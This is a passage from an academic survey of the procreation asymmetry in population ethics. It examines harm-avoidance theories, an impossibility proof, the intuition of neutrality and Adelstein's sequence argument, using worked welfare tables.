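The trouble comes from the option of having a miserable child, which the theories themselves forbid. If Wilma's only options were to stay childless or take the cure, all the theories would let her stay childless, because 10 is better for her than 2. In a more realistic example from Campbell and Kaczmarek, a couple in a poor country would be happier with a child than without one, but could send the child to relatives in a rich country, where it would do much better. If the child would gain more than the couple would lose by parting with it, these theories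 forbid them to stay childless and require them to have the child and send it away.

An actualist could reply that Wilma may give extra weight to her own interests. Campbell and Kaczmarek answer with a case in which a stranger decides whether Pebbles will exist, and the choice affects Wilma as before. The stranger has nothing at stake, but it still seems permissible not to create Pebbles.

"The Parent Trap" also tries to repair Spencer's theory. One repair permits every option when none passes the theory's test, which lets Wilma stay childless. But suppose that having a child with a hellish life would make Wilma very slightly better off, and her only alternative is to stay childless. If she has the child, neither option passes, so the repaired theory permits what she did. A second repair, which permits an option if the option that defeats it is itself defeated, has the same implication. Hierarchical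 actualism avoids this implication because staying childless involves far less regret, but it does not let Wilma stay childless in the original case. Nobody seems to have found an actualist theory that gets both cases right, though the paper does not show that every possible actualist theory must fail.

### Forbidding only harm

Harm-avoidance theories avoid this problem. If Wilma stays childless, she loses 2 compared with the best she could have had. Pebbles would lose 11 if she were born without the cure, and Wilma would lose 10 by taking it. Under a rule that minimises total loss, Wilma should therefore stay childless. Campbell and Kaczmarek attribute theories of this kind to Melinda Roberts and to early work by Michael McDermott.

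The simplest version of the rule measures each person's loss against the best available outcome for that person, and counts only losses to people who exist. It supports both halves of the asymmetry, since people who are never created lose nothing. But consider a parent with three options:

| Choice | Parent | Child | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| No child | 10 | does not exist | 0 |
| Child at 5 | 10 | 5 | 3 |
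| Child at 8 | 6 | 8 | 4 |

The rule requires the parent to have no child, even though a life at 5 is good for the child and requires no sacrifice from the parent. If the parent could not have given the child a life at 8, the loss would have been zero and the rule would have permitted a life at 5. The child's only grievance is that its life could have been better, but under the rule the parent must avoid that grievance by not having the child. Jacob Ross raised this problem, called improvable-life avoidance, in 2015.

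The rule does worse in a version of Ross's example. You can give Anne a life at 1, give Anne and Bob lives at 10 each, or give Anne −2,000 and Bob 1,000. The total losses are 9, 990 and 2,010, so the rule requires the first option. The second would be much better for Anne and worse for nobody. The rule forbids it only because Bob could have had 1,000 if Anne had been given a terrible life.

In 2019 McDermott proposed a better rule, under which a person can reasonably object to an act only if some alternative both is better for her and involves less total loss. Bob cannot object to a life at 10, because the only option that is better for him involves more total loss. Unfortunately, Anne cannot object to a life at 1 either, so the rule permits that too.

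Joe Horton's theory, from 2021, avoids this. As Thornley explains it, a person who has not consented to an act can reasonably object to it if there is an alternative that meets four conditions:

- it is better for her
- it gives a greater total of well-being to the people who exist as things are
- it gives the people who would exist under it a greater total than the act gives to those who exist now
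- nobody can reasonably object to it

On this theory, an act is permissible if nobody can reasonably object to it. In the example of the parent, a child with a life at 5 would prefer one at 8, but that would reduce the total for parent and child from 15 to 14. The child therefore has no reasonable objection, and the parent may have the child at 5. The parent may also stay childless. In Ross's example, the theory requires giving Anne and Bob 10 each, which seems right.

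Thornley found two problems, one for Horton's theory and one for Abelard Podgorski's. The first arises when you can create Amy alone at 1, Amy and Bobby at 49 each, or Bobby alone at 100. If you create both, Bobby can object, because he could have had 100 and the total would have been 100 instead of 98. If you create Amy alone, she can object that she could have had 49, but her objection fails because Bobby could reasonably object to creating both. Horton's theory therefore permits you to create Amy alone at 1 and forbids you to create both people at 49.

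Horton had already discussed a similar case in which both lives were at 1, and he defended his verdict by comparing it with another case. If you can create nobody, Amy at 1, or Amy at 100, you may create nobody but may not create Amy at 1, though neither option is worse for anyone than the other. An act can therefore be wrong even if it is worse for nobody than a permissible alternative. Thornley replies that this removes one argument against Horton's verdict but does not make the verdict more believable. The verdict is especially hard to believe when both lives are at 49, because Amy would be far better off than she would be alone.

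An earlier version of *Improving Lives and Avoiding Harm* (Campbell and Kaczmarek 2024) suggests a different answer to another case with this structure. Perhaps the only permissible option is to create the person at 100, because no one loses by it. But Horton claims that when the only options are to create one of two different happy people, you may create either. If that is right, you could create Amy at 1 instead of Bobby at 100, yet adding a third option, in which Amy is better off, would make it wrong to create her at 1. This is again improvable-life avoidance, but in a milder form, since you would at least have to create someone with a splendid life.

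Podgorski compares options in pairs. Someone has a complaint against an option if the other option in the pair is better for her, or if she has a miserable life under it and would not exist under the other. A happy life that exists under only one of the two options counts as an answer to complaints against that option. The option with the smaller total of unanswered complaints defeats the other. An option is permissible unless some rival defeats both it and everything that it defeats.

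Thornley's example starts with a choice between Amy alone at welfare 100 and Amy at 0 with Bobby at 2. Amy's complaint against the second option has a strength of 100, and Bobby's happy life offsets only 2 of it, so you must choose the first. Thornley then adds a third option, Bobby alone at 1. The second option defeats the third because Bobby is slightly better off, but the first does not, because nobody has a complaint in that comparison. The first option therefore no longer defeats everything the second defeats, so the second becomes permissible. You may now reduce Amy's welfare from 100 to 0 merely because you could also have made Bobby's life slightly worse. Thornley calls this problem impairable-life acceptance.

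### Aaron's unfulfilled potential

Horton's theory also permits you to create the less happy of two different people, since neither could complain. Aaron (2023), in *A Less Bad Theory of the Procreation Asymmetry and the Non-Identity Problem*, tries to avoid this while holding that there are moral reasons to prevent the bad but never to promote the good. He counts it as bad when a life falls short of what members of its kind can achieve. A person who dies at thirty after a happy life leaves more potential unfulfilled than one who dies at seventy, so on his view you should create the longer-lived person even if neither would ever suffer.

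This also gives Aaron a reply to McMahan's charge that the strict asymmetry is ad hoc. On Aaron's view, the goods in a life do not give us reasons even when we treat an existing patient. We should help the patient because they would otherwise fall short of a full life. But the theory has to count a missing good as a misfortune only for people who exist, and someone who doubts the asymmetry will probably doubt this too.

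Aaron also accepts that adding a third option can change how the first two compare. If you can create either nobody or someone who would live thirty happy years, neither seems morally preferable. If you could also create someone who would live seventy happy years, creating the shorter life seems worse than creating nobody. He thinks a good life can justify the bad it contains, but not if another life would contain at least as much good and less bad.

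### The impossibility proof

Clever rules handle some of these cases, but Campbell and Kaczmarek (2026) prove in *Improving Lives and Avoiding Harm* that any rule that handles the rest has a serious drawback. The proof applies to every theory that accepts Harmless Permission, the principle that an act is permissible if it results in no harm. A person suffers harm in their sense if an alternative would have made her better off, or if she is miserable and would not have existed under an alternative. The proof sets aside rights, promises, and choices between creating different people, so a theory cannot avoid the result by adding a duty to create the happier person.

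The proof uses a choice that affects Ella, who will exist whatever happens, and a large number of possible people:

| Choice | Ella | Each of the others |
|---|---|---|
| Ella Alone | −9 | does not exist |
| Modest Lives | 1 | 1 |
| Splendid Lives | −10 | 1,000 |

Besides Harmless Permission, it relies on four principles:

- Non-Sadistic Dominance Addition: it is wrong to choose an option that makes everyone miserable if another would give the same people, and some extra people, equally good happy lives.
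- Less-Improvable Life Acceptance: suppose that at most one person loses by an act, and an alternative would be even worse for her. If that alternative is not obligatory when there are only these two options, adding others does not make it obligatory.
- Limit Permissible Harm: an act is wrong if it harms vastly more people than the alternatives do, and harms each of them vastly more.
- No Dilemmas: at least one option is permissible in choices like this one.

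The contradiction takes five steps:

1. If the only options are Ella Alone and Splendid Lives, Ella Alone harms nobody, because Ella would otherwise be at −10. It is therefore permissible, and Splendid Lives is not obligatory.
2. When Modest Lives becomes available, only Ella loses under Ella Alone, and Splendid Lives is still worse for her. So Splendid Lives is still not obligatory.
3. Since some option must be permissible, and Splendid Lives is not the only permissible one, Ella Alone or Modest Lives must be permissible.
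4. Ella Alone is wrong, because it makes everyone who exists miserable and Modest Lives would make Ella and the others equally happy.
5. Modest Lives is also wrong if there are enough others and each loses enough by having 1 instead of 1,000.

A harm-avoidance theory must therefore have one of four bad results: it permits making everyone miserable when everyone could have been happy, it requires giving Ella an even worse life because her bad life could have been better, it places no limit on how much extra harm a permissible act can do, or it leaves the agent with no permissible option. Horton's and McDermott's theories have the first result. Both permit Ella Alone even when there is only one other person.

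The proof needs one small correction. As printed, Limit Permissible Harm lets the limit on harm differ from one set of options to another, which makes it trivially true, since one can always set the limit above any harm in the set. The fifth step needs the same limit for every choice, which is clearly what the principle is meant to require.

Rejecting Harmless Permission is not an easy way to avoid the result, because the proof uses it only to show that you need not make Ella more miserable in order to create happy people. Anyone who thinks there is no duty to create happy people when doing so makes no one worse off will find it hard to accept such a duty when it makes Ella worse off. Campbell and Kaczmarek therefore think their result threatens the permission version of the asymmetry itself.

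They consider accepting a dilemma the least promising way out, because the case does not seem impossible to resolve. They consider accepting sadism the next least promising. One could instead reject Less-Improvable Life Acceptance by appealing to permitting reasons like Pummer's. Perhaps the happiness of the others weakens the reason against Splendid Lives, which makes that option obligatory once there is also a reason against Ella Alone. But suppose you can leave Georgia at 100, raise her to 101 by creating someone at −1,000, or leave her at 100 and create Irving at 1,000. Georgia loses 1 unless you create the miserable person, so there are equally strong reasons against the other two options. Only the option with Irving includes a happy life that weakens the reason against it, so on this view you must create him. That conflicts with the asymmetry, because those two options differ only in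 Irving's happy life.

This leaves Limit Permissible Harm, which Campbell and Kaczmarek think is the easiest to reject. A defender could hold that sparing people who will exist anyway from harm always comes before improving the happy lives of people whose existence depends on the choice. Modest Lives would then be obligatory no matter how many other people there were. Campbell and Kaczmarek object that this priority is extreme. Suppose Josie could have a welfare level of 100 alone, 101 alongside others at 1, or 99 alongside the same others at 99. Absolute priority requires giving Josie 101, which Campbell and Kaczmarek think is wrong even if there is only one other person.

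A defender of the asymmetry could avoid that result by giving priority only to existing people who would otherwise be *miserable*. Josie is happy under every option, so the others may come first, but Ella is miserable unless you choose Modest Lives. The narrower priority still implies that sparing Ella a life at −9 matters more than any number of people each gaining 999. This is hard to accept, but those people would be happy even without the gain, and the implication may be easier to believe than any of the other three results.

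## Whether it is consistent with a ranking of outcomes

A theory can classify acts as right or wrong without ranking outcomes, but the value version of the asymmetry is a claim about which outcomes are better. Philosophers usually discuss its claim about happy lives as the intuition of neutrality, the idea that adding a person whose well-being falls within some range makes the world neither better nor worse. On the strict asymmetry, this range includes every happy life.

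In *Should We Value Population?*, Broome (2005) admits that he shares the intuition and points out how much people rely on it. When economists value safer roads, they count the survivors' extra years of life but almost never the lives of the descendants who will exist as a result. Leaving out these lives makes sense only if they are neutral. Broome nevertheless argues that we should reject the intuition.

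### The inconsistency

Suppose one person will exist at 5 whatever happens. World A contains nobody else, world B also contains Maya at 5, and world C contains Maya at 6. If "neutral" means that adding someone leaves the world equally good, a contradiction follows:

1. A and B are equally good, because B merely adds a happy person.
2. A and C are equally good, for the same reason.
3. So B and C are equally good.
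4. But C is better than B, because it is better for Maya and no worse for anyone else.

Steps 1 and 2 assume that more than one level of well-being is neutral, and that two outcomes are equally good if neither is better than the other. Step 3 assumes that equal goodness is transitive. Step 4 assumes that if two outcomes contain the same people, and one is better for somebody and at least as good for everybody, then that outcome is better. Broome calls this the principle of personal good. The whole argument also assumes that the comparison between two outcomes does not depend on which other outcomes are available.

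The value version denies only that happy people make the world better, so it leaves open that they make it worse. Frick shows that if A is not worse than C, and any two outcomes are either equally good or one is better, then A is at least as good as C and therefore better than B. Adding Maya at 5 would then make the world worse, as would adding anyone else whose life could have been happier, which few defenders of the asymmetry want to say.

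None of this refutes the permission version on its own. *The Welfare Economics of Population* (Broome 1996) describes a couple who face a choice like this one. Most of us would say that they may stay childless or have a child with the happier life, but should not have the child with the less happy life if they could give it the happier one. If the happier life were impossible, they could have the child with the less happy life too. These judgements are consistent because permissibility is not a relation between two outcomes, so it need not be transitive.

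### Incommensurable worlds

The most popular escape is to say that A is incommensurable with both B and C. Neither is better than A, and neither is exactly as good. Incommensurability is not transitive, so C can still be better than B. The trouble starts when other people's well-being changes as well:

| World | Existing person | Added person |
|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | does not exist |
| D | 4 | 6 |
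| E | 5 | 3 |
| F | 4 | does not exist |
| G | 6 | 1 |

D seems better than E, since its total is 10 instead of 8 and its worse-off person has 4 instead of 3. If A were better than D, it would therefore also be better than E. But E only adds a happy person to A, so neutrality implies that A is not better than E. It follows that A is not better than D, even though the existing person is worse off in D and the only other change is the addition of a happy person. Broome calls this kind of neutrality greedy, because the added person cancels out the existing person's loss.

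D is not better than A either. A is better than F, so if D were better than A, D would also be better than F, even though D merely adds a happy person to F. And if A and D were equally good, A would again be better than E. So A and D must be incommensurable.

Greediness matters in practice because large events change how many people will ever live. Broome, in *Climate Change and Population Ethics*, cites an estimate that without strong action climate change will be killing around 7 million people a year by 2100. It will also change the number of births, and the effect on population will grow over generations. If the neutral range is wide, this population change implies that climate change is probably not bad overall, despite the deaths, which Broome finds absurd.

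Rabinowicz (2009), in *Broome and the Intuition of Neutrality*, replies that "neutral" can mean two things. If it means that adding a person leaves the value of the world exactly the same, the addition could not make up for a loss. But the intuition is only that the addition, on its own, makes the world neither better nor worse, so adding a person could still affect the overall comparison when something else changes too.

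Rabinowicz also explains where the incommensurability comes from. Suppose each of us may choose a threshold within the neutral range and prefer worlds by adding up how far each person is above or below it. With a threshold of 4, A scores 1 and D scores 2, so we would prefer D. With a threshold of 5.5, A scores −0.5 and D scores −1, so we would prefer A. Rabinowicz thinks neither world is better because either preference is permissible.

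Broome's own theory doesn't clearly do better on climate change either. It has a single neutral level, but the location of that level is vague. Rabinowicz imagines reducing two people's wellbeing from 30 and 40 to 3 each while adding a hundred people at 3. If the neutral level is 1, the change raises the value of the world from 68 to 204. If the level is 3, the change lowers it from 64 to 0. If the level is vague between 1 and 3, it is indeterminate whether the change is bad, which is hardly more believable than incommensurability.

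This is a good reply to the charge that greedy neutrality is incoherent, but it does not restore the permission to ignore changes in population that made the intuition so useful. Greedy neutrality can also cancel out gains. In the table, E seems better than G because its total is higher and its worse-off person has more. So if G were better than A, E would also be better than A, which neutrality rules out. G is therefore not better than A, even though the existing person gains and the added person is happy.

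The strict asymmetry makes this worse because it puts no upper limit on the neutral range. Suppose an existing person is in torment at −100. Raising her to 100 and creating someone at 10 produces a lower total than leaving her at −100 and creating someone at 300, so it is worse if totals decide. But neutrality implies that the option with the higher total is no improvement on leaving her at −100 and creating no one. Curing her and creating a happy person is therefore not an improvement either. In Rabinowicz's terms, anyone with a threshold above 210 would prefer to leave her in torment. A defender can avoid this by denying that totals settle comparisons between outcomes with the same people, and giving extra weight to the badly off.

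In *Neutral-Set Views and Imprecise Exchange Rates in Population Axiology*, Thornley strengthens the objection by considering lives that contain nothing bad, only a period of dreamless sleep and a little happiness. If such lives fall within the neutral range, adding enough of them to a very good population makes it not better than a population full of suffering. The objection also applies to theories that give extra weight to the badly off before adding up everyone's well-being.

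### An argument from lotteries

Tarsney, Lederman and Spears (2024), in *Share the Sugar*, offer a different argument against incommensurability, about choices whose outcomes depend on chance. It has three main principles:

- Negative Dominance: one lottery is better than another only if at least one of its possible outcomes is at least as good as some possible outcome of the other.
- Personal Good: if everyone has the same chance of existing in two lotteries, and one lottery gives somebody better prospects and everybody else equally good ones, that lottery is better.
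- Small Improvements: if a world is incommensurable with two others, some change for better or worse in one person's life leaves it incommensurable with both.

Now suppose a coin toss will decide whether Kim and Lee exist:

| Lottery | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| One Child | only Kim, at 5 | only Lee, at 5 |
| Both or Neither | Kim at 5.1 and Lee at 5 | nobody |

In each lottery, Kim and Lee each have a 50% chance of existing. Lee's prospects are the same in both lotteries, and Kim's are slightly better in Both or Neither, so Personal Good implies that Both or Neither is better. But each outcome of Both or Neither contains either two people or none, while each outcome of One Child contains exactly one. If adding a happy person produces incommensurability, and the extra 0.1 is too small to remove it, then neither outcome of Both or Neither is at least as good as either outcome of One Child.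 Negative Dominance then implies that Both or Neither is not better.

Tarsney and colleagues think that someone who wants to keep incommensurability should reject Negative Dominance, and Rabinowicz's thresholds show why this is reasonable. For any threshold *t*, One Child scores 5 − *t* however the coin lands, while Both or Neither scores either 10.1 − 2*t* or 0, which averages 5.05 − *t*. Everyone who goes by the average should therefore prefer Both or Neither, though they will disagree about which of its outcomes makes it attractive. Negative Dominance compares outcomes one pair at a time, so it doesn't take this agreement into account.

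Tarsney and colleagues suggest a weaker principle that takes account of it. On every acceptable way of completing the ranking, some outcome of the better lottery must be better than some outcome of the other, but it need not be the same outcome each time. This principle keeps much of the appeal of Negative Dominance. However, several defenders of incommensurability have built theories of risk on an even stronger version of Negative Dominance, and they would have to give up those theories. Egalitarians might instead reject Personal Good because it ignores how equal the outcomes are, but that objection has no special connection with incommensurability.

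### Letting the ranking depend on the options

Frick keeps the value version by holding that how two outcomes compare can depend on what else is available. On his view, which outcome is better depends on our reasons for bringing about one instead of the other. He thinks that if an option makes the world better, there must be some reason to choose it. Since he has argued that there is no reason to create people just because they would be happy, he concludes that creating them does not make the world better.

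Reasons can depend on which options are available, so whether one outcome is better than another can too. On a view of this kind, A and B can be equally good when they are the only options. If C is also available, B leaves Maya worse off than she could have been, so B can be worse than A. This avoids the contradiction because the ranking of A and B in one choice need not hold in the other. This view also matches what most of us would say about Broome's couple.

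This view gives up a single ranking of worlds. We could not say whether a world with Maya at 5 is better than one without her unless we also knew what else somebody could have done. That is awkward for a historian comparing two possible pasts, or for an economist who wants to value a policy before listing every alternative. Frick accepts that there is no such ranking, but many people who find the value version attractive probably thought they were making a claim about the worlds themselves.

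The rule for adjusting the ranking must also be chosen carefully. Broome examines a two-stage procedure by the economist Partha Dasgupta. The first stage groups the options by who would exist and selects the one with the highest total wellbeing in each group. In the second stage, the existing people choose among the selected options, giving less weight to anyone who does not yet exist. For simplicity, suppose they give such people no weight.

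Two parents have 4 each and their only child has 5. They could have a second child and leave the first with 6 and the second with 1, or give both children 4. If the second child would be the same person either way, the equal option beats the unequal one, because its total is 16 rather than 15. But it would give the existing family 12, and they have 13 now, so the parents should stop at one child. If the second child would be a different person in each option, the unequal option is not ruled out in this way. It would give the existing family 14, so the parents should choose it. It is hard to believe that what they should do depends on whether the second child would be the same person in both options. Frick's view need not have this problem, because he thinks it is better to create a happier person than a different, less happy one.

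### A single neutral level

Broome replaces the neutral range with a single neutral level. Each person contributes their well-being minus that level, so people above it make the world better and people below it make the world worse. This is a proper ranking, but it is inconsistent with the second half of the value version, that adding a happy person does not make the world better.

The right level is also hard to determine. If it is zero, we get what Derek Parfit called the Repugnant Conclusion, that any population with wonderful lives is worse than some much larger population whose lives are barely worth living. If the level is 3, we get the Sadistic Conclusion, which also threatened McMahan's view. One miserable person at −10 contributes −13, while fourteen happy people at 2 contribute −14 in total, so adding the miserable person would be better. Making the level vague softens both problems,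 but Rabinowicz notes that this can still leave unsettled whether adding the miserable person is better.

Broome suggests that part of the intuition may survive as a claim about our responsibilities, which would save the permission version. It could also save the reasons version, but only if improving the world doesn't always give us some reason to act. Frick thinks it always does, though he mentions that Michael Tooley believes happy people make the world better but we have no moral reason to create them.

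### Whether humanity's continuation would be bad

Suppose we keep the value version and the neutral range. If humanity continues, many future people will be happy, which does not make the world better, and some will be miserable, which makes it worse. It seems to follow that humanity's continuation would be bad.

Andreas Mogensen answers that greedy neutrality blocks this inference, as Southan explains in *Summary*. Suppose Poppy exists at welfare level 5 and we could add Diego and Eva at 1 each. Since both would be happy, this would not be worse than adding nobody. We could instead add Diego at −1 and Eva at 5. This seems better than adding both at 1, because Eva gains 4 and Diego loses only 2. If adding nobody were better than this second option, it would also be better than adding both at 1, which would contradict neutrality. So the second option is not worse than adding nobody, even though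 Diego would be miserable.

The same reasoning applies within a life. Benatar accepts that a life with no bad in it is not worse than never existing. Suppose such a life has a welfare of 1 in each half. A life with 5 in one half and −1 in the other seems better, so it cannot be worse than never existing either. If this is right, the asymmetry between the goods and bads in a life does not support antinatalism.

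Mogensen's argument relies on Eva's gain outweighing Diego's misery. Someone who thinks that no amount of happiness for one person can make up for another's misery will reject that step, and may have to accept that continuing is bad. The argument also does not imply that continuing is good. As Broome points out, many people attracted to neutrality also think human extinction would be terrible. They need some reason for this other than the happiness of future people, and Frick argues that the asymmetry is compatible with such a reason.

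Real decisions about extinction usually change only its probability. Teruji Thomas has developed versions of the asymmetry for such choices, using principles that reduce them to choices that involve no uncertainty or only one person.

### Adelstein's sequence of buttons

Adelstein (2024), in *The Sequence Argument Against the Procreation Asymmetry*, tries to show that even the claim about reasons is untenable. Pressing one button would create a happy person who lives for 70 years and give an elderly stranger an extra year of life. Once you have pressed it, a second button becomes available, which would extend the new person's life to 90 years but cancel the stranger's extra year. Pressing both simply creates someone who will live for 90 happy years. The argument has three principles:

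- Generative Improvement: you should press a button that benefits an existing person and creates a happy one, even if the second button will then be available.
- Modification Improvement: once the new person is certain to exist, you should cancel the existing person's benefit to give the new person a much larger one.
- Sequential Desirability: if you should press several buttons in order, you should press a single button that has the same effects.

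Together they imply that you should press a button that only creates a happy person. Adelstein uses "should" to mean that you have most reason to do it, not that you are obliged to, so the permission version could still be true. The argument can also be made in terms of value. If pressing the first button improves the world, and pressing the second improves it again, then by transitivity the world with the extra person is better than the original.

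Rejecting Sequential Desirability would not help much. A defender would still have to explain why there is reason to press two buttons when there is no reason to bring about their combined effect. Modification Improvement is also hard to deny, since both people will exist by then and one would gain far more than the other would lose. That leaves Generative Improvement, which defenders can reject in two ways.

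Those who accept incommensurability can deny that the first button improves the world, just as they deny that G is better than A. Adelstein replies that the button benefits someone and harms nobody. He adds that his argument needs only some benefit large enough to make creating the happy person worthwhile, provided that a still larger benefit to the new person would justify cancelling it. In his example, the first button gives an existing person 70 more happy years, which could later be exchanged for 300 more for the new person. Most people would want to press the first button. If they would also make the exchange, the neutral range does not block his argument. A defender could refuse the exchange by giving priority to the worse off, but would then have to reject Modification Improvement in this case.

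Those who think the comparison between two outcomes depends on which other options are available can say that the first button is worth pressing only if the second will not be used. Adelstein thinks it is irrational to turn down an option because it would lead to another good option. He also points out that their view could favour a first button that gives the stranger 8 units of well-being over one that gives 10, if the 10-unit button is the only one that leads to the second button.

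But this preference makes sense if you know what you will do later. The stranger will never receive the 10 units, because you will cancel them, but will receive the 8. If the only reason to press the first button was to help the stranger, you no longer have that reason once you know you will take the help away. The defender does have to accept the odd conclusion that, before pressing the first button, you should hope not to press the second, even though pressing it will be right when the time comes.
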